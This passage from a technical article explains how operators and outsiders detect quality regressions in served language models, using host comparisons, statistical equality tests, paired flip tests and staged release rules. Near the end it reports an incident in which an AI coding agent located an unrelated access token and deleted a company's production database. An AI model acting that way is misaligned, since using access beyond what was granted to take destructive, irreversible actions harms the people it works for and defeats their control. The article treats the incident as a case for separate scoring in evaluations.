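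The brevity instruction would have been hard to detect for another reason. Anthropic released it on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a tracker had no earlier scores from that model to compare against. Four days of testing would have produced 200 results, and even with a perfect baseline, a three-point drop would have had only about a 13% chance of registering as significant.

Dylan Brown runs a second tracker and sells access to models from several companies. Brown reported in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* (June 2026) that Claude Code's pass rate had fallen to about 52% from a baseline of 65%, the median of the first 14 days after a model's release. Brown describes the drop as significant but gives no daily sample size. With 50 tasks a day, a one-day drop of 13 points would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though a full week at that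 level would be strong evidence. Brown suggests quantization, routing or server load as possible causes but doesn't test any of them. On the same tracker, three successive Codex models scored 58%, 54% and 56%, differences that could easily be noise.

### One model, several hosts

Open-weight models allow a more direct comparison. Anyone can download and serve the weights, so a customer can send the same questions to several companies that claim to run the same model. If one host does much worse, its serving setup is probably the cause.

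In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It ran the 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition 32 times on each host. Several hosts scored 93.3%, while Groq scored 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. A host called CompactifAI had the lowest score, 36.7%. With about 960 answers per host, the 13-point gap between Azure and the leaders is unlikely to be due to chance.

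Microsoft traced its low score to Azure's use of an older version of the serving program vLLM, which ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and gave every request the medium setting. The weights were correct and an individual answer would have looked normal, so a customer who used only Azure would have had no reason to suspect that the high setting did nothing.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, built a test of how well hosts of its models handle tool calls. Moonshot worried that customers choose a host for its price and speed and overlook differences in accuracy. The test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

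The test has two main measures. One checks whether the host's model calls a tool in the same conversations as Moonshot's. If *H* is the number of conversations in which the host's model calls a tool, *M* the number for Moonshot's and *B* the number in which both do, the similarity score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{H + M}.$$

The other, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose arguments have the required format. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* includes these results for Kimi K2 Thinking from November 15, 2025:

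| Service | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,984 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% |

Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than Moonshot, so its similarity score could be at most 93%, even if all its calls matched. That doesn't prove it did worse. Moonshot lists its own Turbo service at 73% or more, presumably because the tests use a temperature of 1, at which the same model can make different choices from one run to the next. Some of the calls Fireworks omitted may also have been unnecessary.

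Schema accuracy has a clearer standard, since software usually rejects malformed calls. But a perfect score doesn't mean the model chose the right action. In the leap-year example, a correctly formatted command to edit the wrong file would count as a success.

Host comparisons can also help engineers repair a fault. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on vLLM, where the first run produced only 218 successful tool calls. One cause was the chat template, which turns a conversation into a single text for the model. The software had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so nothing in the prompt showed where the model's reply should begin. After several repairs to the templates and the handling of empty messages, successful calls rose to 971 with the same weights.

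A poor score can also come from the customer's own settings. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* therefore recommends a configuration for anyone running other benchmarks.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) later widened the test to include image questions, competition mathematics and complete coding tasks. The mathematics problems require long answers, which can expose KV-cache bugs and quantization losses "that short benchmarks hide". Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their systems before serving customers, and it plans a public leaderboard to put pressure on hosts that do badly. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it published the tool-calling test so that others can repeat it.

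Anecdotes are harder to assess. In an online discussion, *Kimi vendor verifier*, one commenter claimed that 20% to 30% of attempted tool calls on Amazon's Bedrock service ended the conversation without any output, but posted no data. A customer could test the claim with a few dozen requests, which should be enough to reveal a fault that common.

### Tests for changed outputs

Closed models have no public weights for a second host to run, and a model's name only partly guarantees that users are getting the same system. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese analysis of complaints about Claude Opus 4.8, distinguishes the model's weights from the system around them. Anthropic promises in its documentation that a model keeps its weights under a fixed API name, but the serving infrastructure may change. The Claude website and apps also use system prompts that Anthropic updates periodically.

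Statistical tests can detect such changes from the answers alone. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester collects answers to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether both sets could come from the same probability distribution. Their preferred test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

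$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)].$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two answers from the API, and *z* and *z′* are two from the trusted copy. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. If the API and the copy behave identically, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, and the result is zero.

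In the earlier toy vocabulary, two words sampled at temperature 1 match 47% of the time, and two sampled at temperature 0.5 match 77% of the time. A word from one setting matches a word from the other 58% of the time, so the discrepancy is 0.47 + 0.77 − 2 × 0.58, or about 0.08. With real samples, the discrepancy will rarely be exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. One method is to pool the two sets of answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the discrepancy for each split.

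If *passed* is the correct word, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of correct answers from 64% to 87%, and raising it back to 1 returns the share to 64%. The test gives the same discrepancy, 0.08, for both changes. It can therefore detect that an operator changed something, but finding out whether the model got better or worse requires a capability evaluation.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test, using an average of ten samples per prompt, had a median power of 77.4% against the alterations they tried, which included quantization. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the output distributions of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

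*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. The researchers tested eight model configurations from three resellers on four benchmarks. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions, and a separate identification method gave consistent results. If the researchers ran every configuration on every benchmark, they made 32 comparisons at the 5% level, so one or two could show a difference by chance. They warn that passing doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

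A newer approach to detecting changes uses token probabilities, which some APIs return with the answer. Suppose a change lowers the probability of the word *passed* from 64% to 62%. A tester who sees only the chosen words would need about 9,100 samples from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a two-sided 5% significance level, but may need only a few requests if the API returns the probabilities.

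Rounding and batching make these probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin and colleagues average out this noise by sending repeated requests that each generate one token and taking the mean of each candidate token's log probability. They could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Their 2026 follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, covers services that return only text. The method is to find prompts on which the model's top candidates are almost tied, because even a slight change to the model can then alter which word appears.

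This sensitivity makes the methods useful for deciding when to run a more expensive evaluation. They would raise far too many false alarms if used to detect capability regressions directly, because a new chip or a harmless rewrite of the serving code could trigger them.

### A cut that users found in the metadata

In July 2026, Codex users found a serving change without needing statistical analysis. The Codex program downloads a catalogue that lists each model's context window, the most tokens it can handle at once. On July 13, the listed window for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, and a user reported it the same day. Codex uses 95% of the listed window, so the usable space fell from 353,400 tokens to 258,400, according to Vaughan's *The 272K Reality*. OpenAI had advertised a window of 1.05 million tokens for the model itself.

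According to release notes on July 18, OpenAI "corrected" the windows to 272,000 tokens. OpenAI did not explain the reduction. Vaughan points out that OpenAI's prices rise for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens and concludes that the limit exists for billing reasons, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

Another user reported that Codex's "performance" had dropped to a third since July 12. In the data behind this claim, the average request took 59.26 seconds on July 19, up from 17.95 a week earlier. The "performance index" of 30.3% is the old time divided by the new one, so it measures speed. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think the quality of the work had fallen.

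Nobody appears to have measured whether the smaller window made Codex complete fewer tasks. There is reason to expect some harm, because Tibo had reported that results got worse as a session went through more compactions. A session with 300,000 tokens of history would have fitted in the old window but now needs at least one compaction. Sessions that stay below 258,400 tokens should be unaffected, so a benchmark of short repairs would probably show no difference.

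Users could not easily run the comparison themselves. Codex has a setting that overrides the window size, but according to a bug report that Vaughan cites, changing it made automatic compaction fail permanently after the first overflow. Any drop in success on long tasks could then have come from the broken compaction instead of the window size.

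## Statistical tests for a small drop in accuracy

An operator can run the old and new versions of a system on the same tasks on the same day, which outsiders usually can't do. Comparing the results task by task makes a small drop much easier to tell from chance.

### Counting the flips

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted the statistician Quinn McNemar's 1947 test to detect small drops in accuracy. One of their cases is the 8-bit KV cache, whose effect on accuracy Kurtić and colleagues had left open. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, first at its usual 16 bits and then with the cache and the attention step that reads it at 8 bits. The table sorts the 25,282 items by result.

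| | 16-bit cache right | 16-bit cache wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **8-bit cache right** | 9,487 | 1,042 |
| **8-bit cache wrong** | 1,241 | 13,512 |

The original answered 10,728 items correctly and the altered version 10,529, a drop of 0.79 percentage points. On 22,999 items, both versions were right or both were wrong. These items add equally to both scores, so the entire difference comes from the 2,283 flips.

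If the two versions are equally accurate, flips in either direction are equally likely, like heads and tails. Let *b* be the number of items that went from right to wrong, *c* the number that went from wrong to right, and *n* = *b* + *c*. The probability of at least *b* flips for the worse is then

$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

This is the exact one-sided McNemar test. It is one-sided because it tests only for losses, and exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities rather than a normal approximation. With ten flips, *p* is 5.5% if eight are for the worse and 1.1% if nine are, so only the second result is significant at the usual 5% threshold. For the 8-bit cache, *p* is 0.0017%.

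A normal approximation shows how much the pairing helps. Each item contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between the two scores. If the versions are equally accurate, the standard error of the drop is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{2283}}{25282} = 0.19 \text{ points},$$

so the drop of 0.79 points is about 4.2 standard errors. An analyst who wrongly treated the two runs as independent would add the variances of the two scores and get a standard error of 0.44 points. The same drop would then be only 1.8 standard errors, which is borderline evidence. The unpaired calculation includes the luck of getting easy or hard items, but that luck cancels out when both versions answer the same ones.

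A statistically significant drop may still be small enough to accept. The 90% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy with the 8-bit cache is about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so this change would pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin.

### Harmless flips and real losses

Kübler and colleagues tested other changes in the same way. The last column gives the *p*-value from all the benchmarks together.

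| Model | Change | Change in score (points) | Items flipped | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, second run | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One GPU instead of eight | +0.01 | 2.4% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Different serving program | +0.08 | 2.8% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older type of GPU | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8-bit floating point | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
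| Llama 3.1 8B | 8-bit KV cache | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | Below 0.00001 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8-bit KV cache | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8-bit integers | −0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4-bit weights | −39.46 | 53.1% | Below 0.00001 |

In theory, the first four changes should not affect the model's answers. They still flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of items, but the flips balanced out. On the second run, 328 of the 331 flips came from the mathematics benchmark, where the model writes out long solutions.

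The 39-point drop is much too large to have come from ordinary rounding. The researchers spot-checked the same 4-bit file in another serving program and found a far smaller drop, so they suspect a bug in vLLM, the program they had used originally. An accuracy test can therefore also catch software faults, as long as it runs on the software that will serve users.

The results also show a weakness in counting flips regardless of direction, which Dutta and colleagues proposed as a way to detect harm that accuracy scores miss. A 5% limit on flips would reject the 8-bit floating-point version of the 8B model, which lost no accuracy, and approve the 8-bit integer version of the 70B model, which clearly got worse. It would also approve the 8-bit cache on the 70B model. Kübler and colleagues therefore test whether flips for the worse outnumber flips for the better.

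### Combining several benchmarks

The 8-bit cache's effect on the 8B model varied by benchmark. On hard mathematics, 448 items went from correct to incorrect and 347 from incorrect to correct, a loss of two points. On GPQA's science questions and on IFEval, which tests instruction following, equal numbers of items changed in each direction. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to reach a single decision from such mixed results.

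The pooled test combines the flips from every benchmark into one set. It works best when a change slightly lowers accuracy on every benchmark, but a large unaffected benchmark can hide a drop on a small one.

The max-drop test looks for the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss. For each one it computes

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

which is 3.6 for the mathematics items, and keeps the largest value. The largest of six values will often be fairly high by chance, so a program simulates thousands of sets of coin tosses to find out how high it normally gets. For the 8-bit cache this gives *p* = 0.0009.

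Fisher's method first runs the exact test on each benchmark. It then combines the *T* separate *p*-values into

$$\chi^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i$$

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom. Several moderately small *p*-values can then add up to strong evidence. In simulations, the pooled test found evenly spread damage most often, the max-drop test was best when only one benchmark suffered, and Fisher's method came between them in both cases.

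Kübler and colleagues flag a change if any of the three tests is significant at 5%. This rule would flag at most 15% of harmless changes. In practice the rate is lower because all three tests use the same flips and often give the same result.

### Detecting the 4% regression

In the earlier example of a change that damages 4% of conversations, a preference test needed 15,500 votes. Suppose the operator instead scores both versions on tasks with known answers, accuracy falls by four points and 10% of the items flip, 7% for the worse and 3% for the better. If *φ* is the share of items that flip and *δ* is the drop in accuracy, the number of items needed for 80% power at the one-sided 5% level is about

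$$N = \frac{6.18\,\varphi}{\delta^2} = \frac{6.18 \times 0.10}{0.04^2} \approx 390.$$

The exact test needs a few dozen more items because the number of flips must be a whole number. The total is still about a fortieth of the number of votes.

| Drop in accuracy | 4% of items flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 155 | 390 | 770 |
| 1 point | 2,500 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 0.3 points | 27,000 | 69,000 | 137,000 |

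Very small drops still take many test items to detect. Kübler and colleagues detected the 0.29-point loss on the 70B model with 20,282 items. If that was the true loss, the pooled test would detect it only about 60% of the time.

An operator can save money by dropping items that never flip, since they don't affect the test. To find them among MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified model ten times at a temperature of 0.3. It gave the same result every time, right or wrong, on 5,604 questions. Without these, the set was almost half the size but kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights. (The paper counts 6,807 remaining questions, although subtraction gives 6,428.)

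However, if a change damages easy tasks, trimming the questions that the old version always gets right could remove much of the evidence, because those results can change only from right to wrong. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping a random sample of these questions and giving each one extra weight.

### When the items don't match the traffic

The figure of 390 applies only if the change damages the test items as often as it damages users' work, which is often not the case. If the operator of the 8-bit cache had tested only GPQA and IFEval, they would have seen no sign of a loss, even though the model had become worse at mathematics. One of Kaplan's configurations, which skipped the later layers of the network, lost 0.7 rating points on English prose and 2.5 on hard mathematics, where it solved 6 of 27 problems, down from 19.

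Adding tasks that don't trigger the regression, such as ones that never leave a Claude Code session idle, only narrows the confidence interval around zero. The *p*-value describes how likely the result is by chance on tasks like those in the set, not whether users do similar tasks.

Real traffic is also hard to score because many of the requests an operator might sample have no answer key, and privacy rules may limit who can read them. Public benchmarks are popular partly because their tasks are easy to check, so they tend to leave out open-ended work and long sessions. An operator could instead write checkable tasks that resemble each major kind of traffic and report accuracy separately for each kind. In the earlier case where a change damages 40% of difficult programming tasks, a few dozen such tasks would be enough to reveal the loss.

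### Rounding errors and repeatable answers

Answers can vary even at temperature zero because the batch size affects the order in which a chip adds numbers, and the chip rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a large Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rewriting the calculations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds,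 compared with 26 seconds for the standard version.

In a long chain of reasoning, a small difference in wording can lead to a different final answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine points across the 12 set-ups. Much of that variation arises because the competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

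With 32-bit calculations, nearly all of this variation disappeared, but full 32-bit serving takes twice as much memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest storing the weights at 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits only for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit serving. But if an operator tests at 32 bits and serves at 16, the test doesn't measure the system that users get. A repeatable run also still depends on luck, because it gives just one of the many answers that small rounding differences could produce. Averaging many runs of the system as served avoids both problems. In the same study, raising the number of runs with random sampling from 16 to 64 cut the reasoning model's standard deviation on the competition from 1.7 points to 0.4.

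### Noise in agent tests

Agents take many steps, so repeated runs have more chances to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures and ran each combination ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

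In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and completed the repair.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce this variation, and it sometimes changed the agent's ability. In one harness, DeepSWE, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. An operator who lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore be testing a much weaker agent than the one users get.

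Many tasks also flip between identical runs in other tests. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests coding agents on web development, 11.5% of one model's tasks and 12.7% of another's changed between passing and failing at temperature zero. Kaplan's unmodified model, run twice at a temperature of 0.7, had different outcomes on 9 of 40 hard problems. If 12% of tasks flip, running each version once on 500 tasks can reliably detect only drops of about four percentage points or more.

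The computers that run an agent's commands also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the computing resources. The score was six points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones. Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes and had no clear effect on the score. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks by methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages.

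On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the set-ups match. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since reset its time, processor and memory limits using Anthropic's method, and has fewer timeouts and errors. An operator comparing two versions can avoid much of this problem by alternating between them on the same machines. Otherwise, heavy load during one version's run could lower its score and be mistaken for a regression.

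### Repeating the runs

Repeated runs help with only part of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation in a model's answers to the same question from the variation due to the choice of questions. With *N* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the measured drop is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right).$$

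More runs reduce only the second term, the variation in answers, but Wang found that this term is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers that threshold to eight points, and averaging runs as well lowers it to two to four.

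Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference about 36. On 500 tasks, that is 9,000 and 36,000 attempts in total. Their calculation accounts only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so even 36 runs would not show that the result holds for other repair tasks.

Analysts can easily misuse repeated runs by counting each one as a new item. Suppose the results change on ten of 100 items, seven for the worse and three for the better. The exact test gives *p* = 17%. If an analyst repeats the evaluation ten times, gets identical results and counts 70 changes for the worse and 30 for the better, *p* falls to about 0.004%, although the repeats add no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each version's results on each item. They then randomly swap the two versions' averages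 within items, repeat this many times, and count how often the swapped data show a drop at least as large as the real one.

On GPT-OSS 20B, with 24 runs of each question, this method detected no loss from an 8-bit KV cache, unlike on Llama 3.1 8B. But cutting the model's context limit from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered its overall score by seven points, because reasoning models need enough context to work through a problem. This serving change caused a clear capability regression, although nobody collected preference ratings on it.

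Many published error bars are also too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is 50% too small, a drop that looks like two standard errors is only one.

### False alarms when every change is tested

A test at the 5% significance level wrongly flags about five of every 100 harmless changes. A company that runs 20 independent benchmarks on each change, and stops the change if any one shows a significant drop, will stop 64% of harmless changes.

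The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, the threshold for each is 0.25%, and each needs about twice as many items to keep the same power. For the 13 altered versions that Kübler and colleagues tested, the threshold would be about 0.4%. The 8-bit cache's effect on the 8B model would still be clearly significant, but the 0.3-point drop on the 70B model would not.

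It would also clear a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, which lost only 0.11 points overall but failed two of the three combined tests. On GPQA, this version's answers went from right to wrong on 17 items and from wrong to right on four. The imbalance could be due to chance or to damage to a narrow skill, and testing on new science questions would be the best way to find out.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how many changes are harmful. Suppose two in 100 changes cause a regression, and the test catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of harmless changes. Of every 100 changes, it will block about 1.6 harmful ones and 4.9 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of its alarms are real. If the operator repeats each failed test on new items and blocks only the changes that fail twice, about 84% of blocked changes will be harmful, but the two tests together will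 catch only 64% of regressions.

Repeating a test until it passes makes a harmful change much more likely to get through. A change with a 20% chance of passing once has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Engineers who want to ship the change may not see this as cheating, since they can reasonably suspect that the first failure was noise. The operator therefore has to set the number of repeats in advance.

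Continuous monitoring creates a similar problem because each repeated test can produce a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% significance level on recent data each time a new result arrives. This practice raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Li uses a test that stays valid however often the operator checks the results. It tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the system has got worse. In a simple version for flips, each flip for the worse multiplies the money by 1.4 and each flip for the better multiplies it by 0.6. If both kinds of flip are equally likely, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every flip and raise the alarm at $20. If 70% of flips are for the worse,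 the money typically reaches $20 after about 36 flips, or roughly 360 items if 10% of items flip.

Li also found that a monitor that pooled all topics missed mild damage confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic could detect it. These monitors used a language model as judge, which its provider may update without notice. Li therefore has the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. If the scores shift, the judge has changed. In all 60 runs in which Li replaced the judge with a newer version, the method detected the change and never attributed it to the system under test.

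## Which tests should block which change

An operator can't require every test for every change, because each test takes time and adds another chance of a false alarm. It makes more sense to choose tests that detect the damage each change could do, and to run the quickest ones first.

### From cheap tests to costly ones

The cheapest test compares new serving code with a slow, trusted reference implementation. Both versions read the same text, and a program compares their probabilities for the next token at each position. If the reference gives token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ and the new code gives it *q*ᵢ, one measure of agreement is

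$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i),$$

which is 100% when the two agree exactly. In the earlier toy vocabulary, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the overlap to 77%. Losing the word *passed*, as Claude sometimes lost its best token in 2025, reduces it to 36%. The test needs no answer key, and the model can't hide the fault by correcting itself later.

Requiring outputs to match exactly is too strict. When Kaplan ran one unmodified model on two machines at temperature zero, the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens. An operator should measure how closely outputs match between two machines known to work correctly, and investigate any new code whose outputs match less closely than that.

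Overlap is a poor guide to the harm done by a deliberate approximation such as quantization. Kaplan found a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.25 between overlap and judged quality across the 3-bit models' individual answers. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, can favor the worse answer because repetitive text is easy to predict. One answer that had collapsed into looping nonsense got a better perplexity score than the original model's answer. Numerical comparison can therefore be used to block a change that should leave the output unchanged, but not to approve one that alters the numbers on purpose.

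Format checks also take little compute. A program can confirm that the chat template is complete, that tool calls are valid and that English answers contain no stray Thai or Korean characters. If a fault puts foreign characters in 0.25% of sessions, a sample of 2,000 sessions has a 99% chance of including at least one affected session. The right tool format depends on the model. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, reports that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches and Anthropic trains its models to replace strings. Heule and Katz work on Cursor, a coding tool that runs models from several companies, and found that a model makes more mistakes with an unfamiliar format.

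Paired accuracy tests come next, with separate results for reasoning, code, long documents and each major language. A change has to pass in every subject, so each test needs more than the usual 80% power. With five independent subjects and 95% power in each, a harmless change passes all five 77% of the time. Reaching 95% power takes about 2,700 items per subject if 10% of items switch between right and wrong and the largest acceptable drop in accuracy is two percentage points.

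Agent tasks cost much more. The operator should run them several times on the exact program that customers download. The runs should cover several kinds of computer, since Codex's deleted settings caused trouble only on some machines, and some sessions should include long pauses.

Some tasks should also require the agent to stop. *Evaluation-First* (2026), a commentary on Cursor's methods, describes an incident in April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cursor, found mismatched credentials in a test environment. It located another access token and deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. The commentary recommends scoring such cases separately, because a high rate of completed tasks could hide them. Nobody has linked the deletion to a serving change, but a shorter prompt or lower effort could plausibly make an agent check less before it acts.

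To test a safety filter, the operator needs harmless requests from the people most likely to trigger it, such as biologists and security engineers. If the new filter blocks or reroutes none of 300 such requests, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

The last step is a gradual release. The operator gives the change to a small share of users and sends its own test tasks through the same public route. Heule and Katz also watch tool errors. They treat any error of unknown cause as a bug and send an alert when the rate of such errors passes a fixed limit. For expected errors, such as an attempt to read a missing file, they compare the rate with a baseline for that tool and model.

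### Rules for each kind of change

No company has published a complete set of rules for which tests should block which changes. The table gives one workable set. All the margins and override rules are judgements, and the last column gives the basis for the choice of tests.

| Change | Tests that should block it | Largest acceptable loss | Who may override | Basis for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
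| Precision of weights or KV cache | Paired accuracy by subject and language; agent tasks | 2 points in any subject | Product head, as an announced trade for price or speed | Evidence for accuracy tests; judgement for agent tasks |
| Low-level code or hardware | Numerical comparison; stray characters; accuracy on each type of machine | No lost top tokens; no more drift than between two sound machines | Nobody, until engineers explain the difference | Evidence from the top-k bug and Codex's older hardware |
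| Sampling settings | Accuracy and agent tasks at the exact settings; malformed commands | 2 points | Product head, for fiction and similar uses | Evidence, mostly from small open models |
| Routing | Hard tasks sent through the public router; a record of which model answered | 2 points for planned rerouting; no misrouting | Product head, for planned rerouting only | Judgement, informed by Claude's misrouted requests |
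| Context handling | Long agent sessions with pauses and repeated summaries | 3 points | Product head, if users can keep the full history | Evidence from Claude Code and Codex |
| Reasoning effort | Hard mathematics and agent tasks | 3 points | Product head, if users can restore the old setting | Evidence |
| System prompt | Accuracy and agent tasks on every model that receives the prompt | 2 points | Product head, as an announced trade | Limited evidence, mainly one 3% drop |
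| Safety filter | Harmless requests from each affected profession | 1 extra refusal or reroute per 100 | Safety head, for an urgent risk and a fixed period | Evidence for the tests |

The margins are looser for long agent tasks because small losses on them are expensive to measure. An operator with more money could set these margins at one point. A medical service might reasonably want tighter margins than a tool for writing stories.

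Whether a test detects the effect of lower reasoning effort depends on how hard its tasks are. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran a model at low, medium and high effort on a program with eight planted faults and on ten mathematics and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, and high effort only made the model slower. Saxton warns that we can learn nothing about long, hard work from such small tests. On the harder tasks of CursorBench 4.1, which come from real coding sessions, Cursor lists Gemini 4 Neon at 63.7% with high effort and 57.7% with medium. Medium effort cost less than half as much per task ($3.07 against $6.54). Switching from high to medium would fail a three-point margin, but a product head might still accept the six-point loss, given the savings, for users who can switch back.

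A margin also means little without enough tasks. *Low-effort-first reasoning* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a company that decided to accept lower effort if the pass rate fell by no more than two points. It tested 17 tasks, and every setting passed the same 16. But each task was worth 5.9 points, so the test could not measure a two-point drop, and a change that breaks 16% of tasks would have a 5% chance of breaking none of the 17.

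The average setting may not show how much the model thinks on individual turns. Boris Cherny of Claude Code (posting as bcherny) examined sessions in which the model had invented details such as a software version and part of a code identifier. All the requests used high effort, but a feature that lets the model decide how long to think had allotted no reasoning to the turns with invented details. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. These sessions came from one user, but they suggest that an operator should record how much the model thinks on each turn as well as the effort setting.

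### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results were good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measurement or testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems. It also removed the source of the fault by replacing the approximate top-k operation with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

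Anthropic made a second round of promises after the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every edit to Claude Code's system prompt. Its engineers will continue to remove lines one at a time to measure the effect of each, and they will apply instructions written for one model only to that model. More of its staff will use the exact public build. Any change that might make the model less intelligent will also get a wider set of tests, a soak period (limited use before everyone receives the change) and a gradual release.

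OpenAI's Codex team improved how it traces user feedback to particular hardware. According to Tibo, it also re-reviewed more than 100 changes to the software between Codex and the model, compared the exact tokens that different versions sent, and set up a permanent team to monitor how Codex performs in real use.

The evidence on whether these remedies work is thin and mixed. Testing each type of machine helped OpenAI find its weaker hardware in October 2025. But in the same inquiry OpenAI missed the deleted settings, which an outside developer explained in January 2026, after the permanent team had been announced. In May 2026 the head of Codex acknowledged two bugs that had affected the previous 48 hours. The acknowledgment came much faster than in the earlier cases, although the bugs may have been easier to spot.

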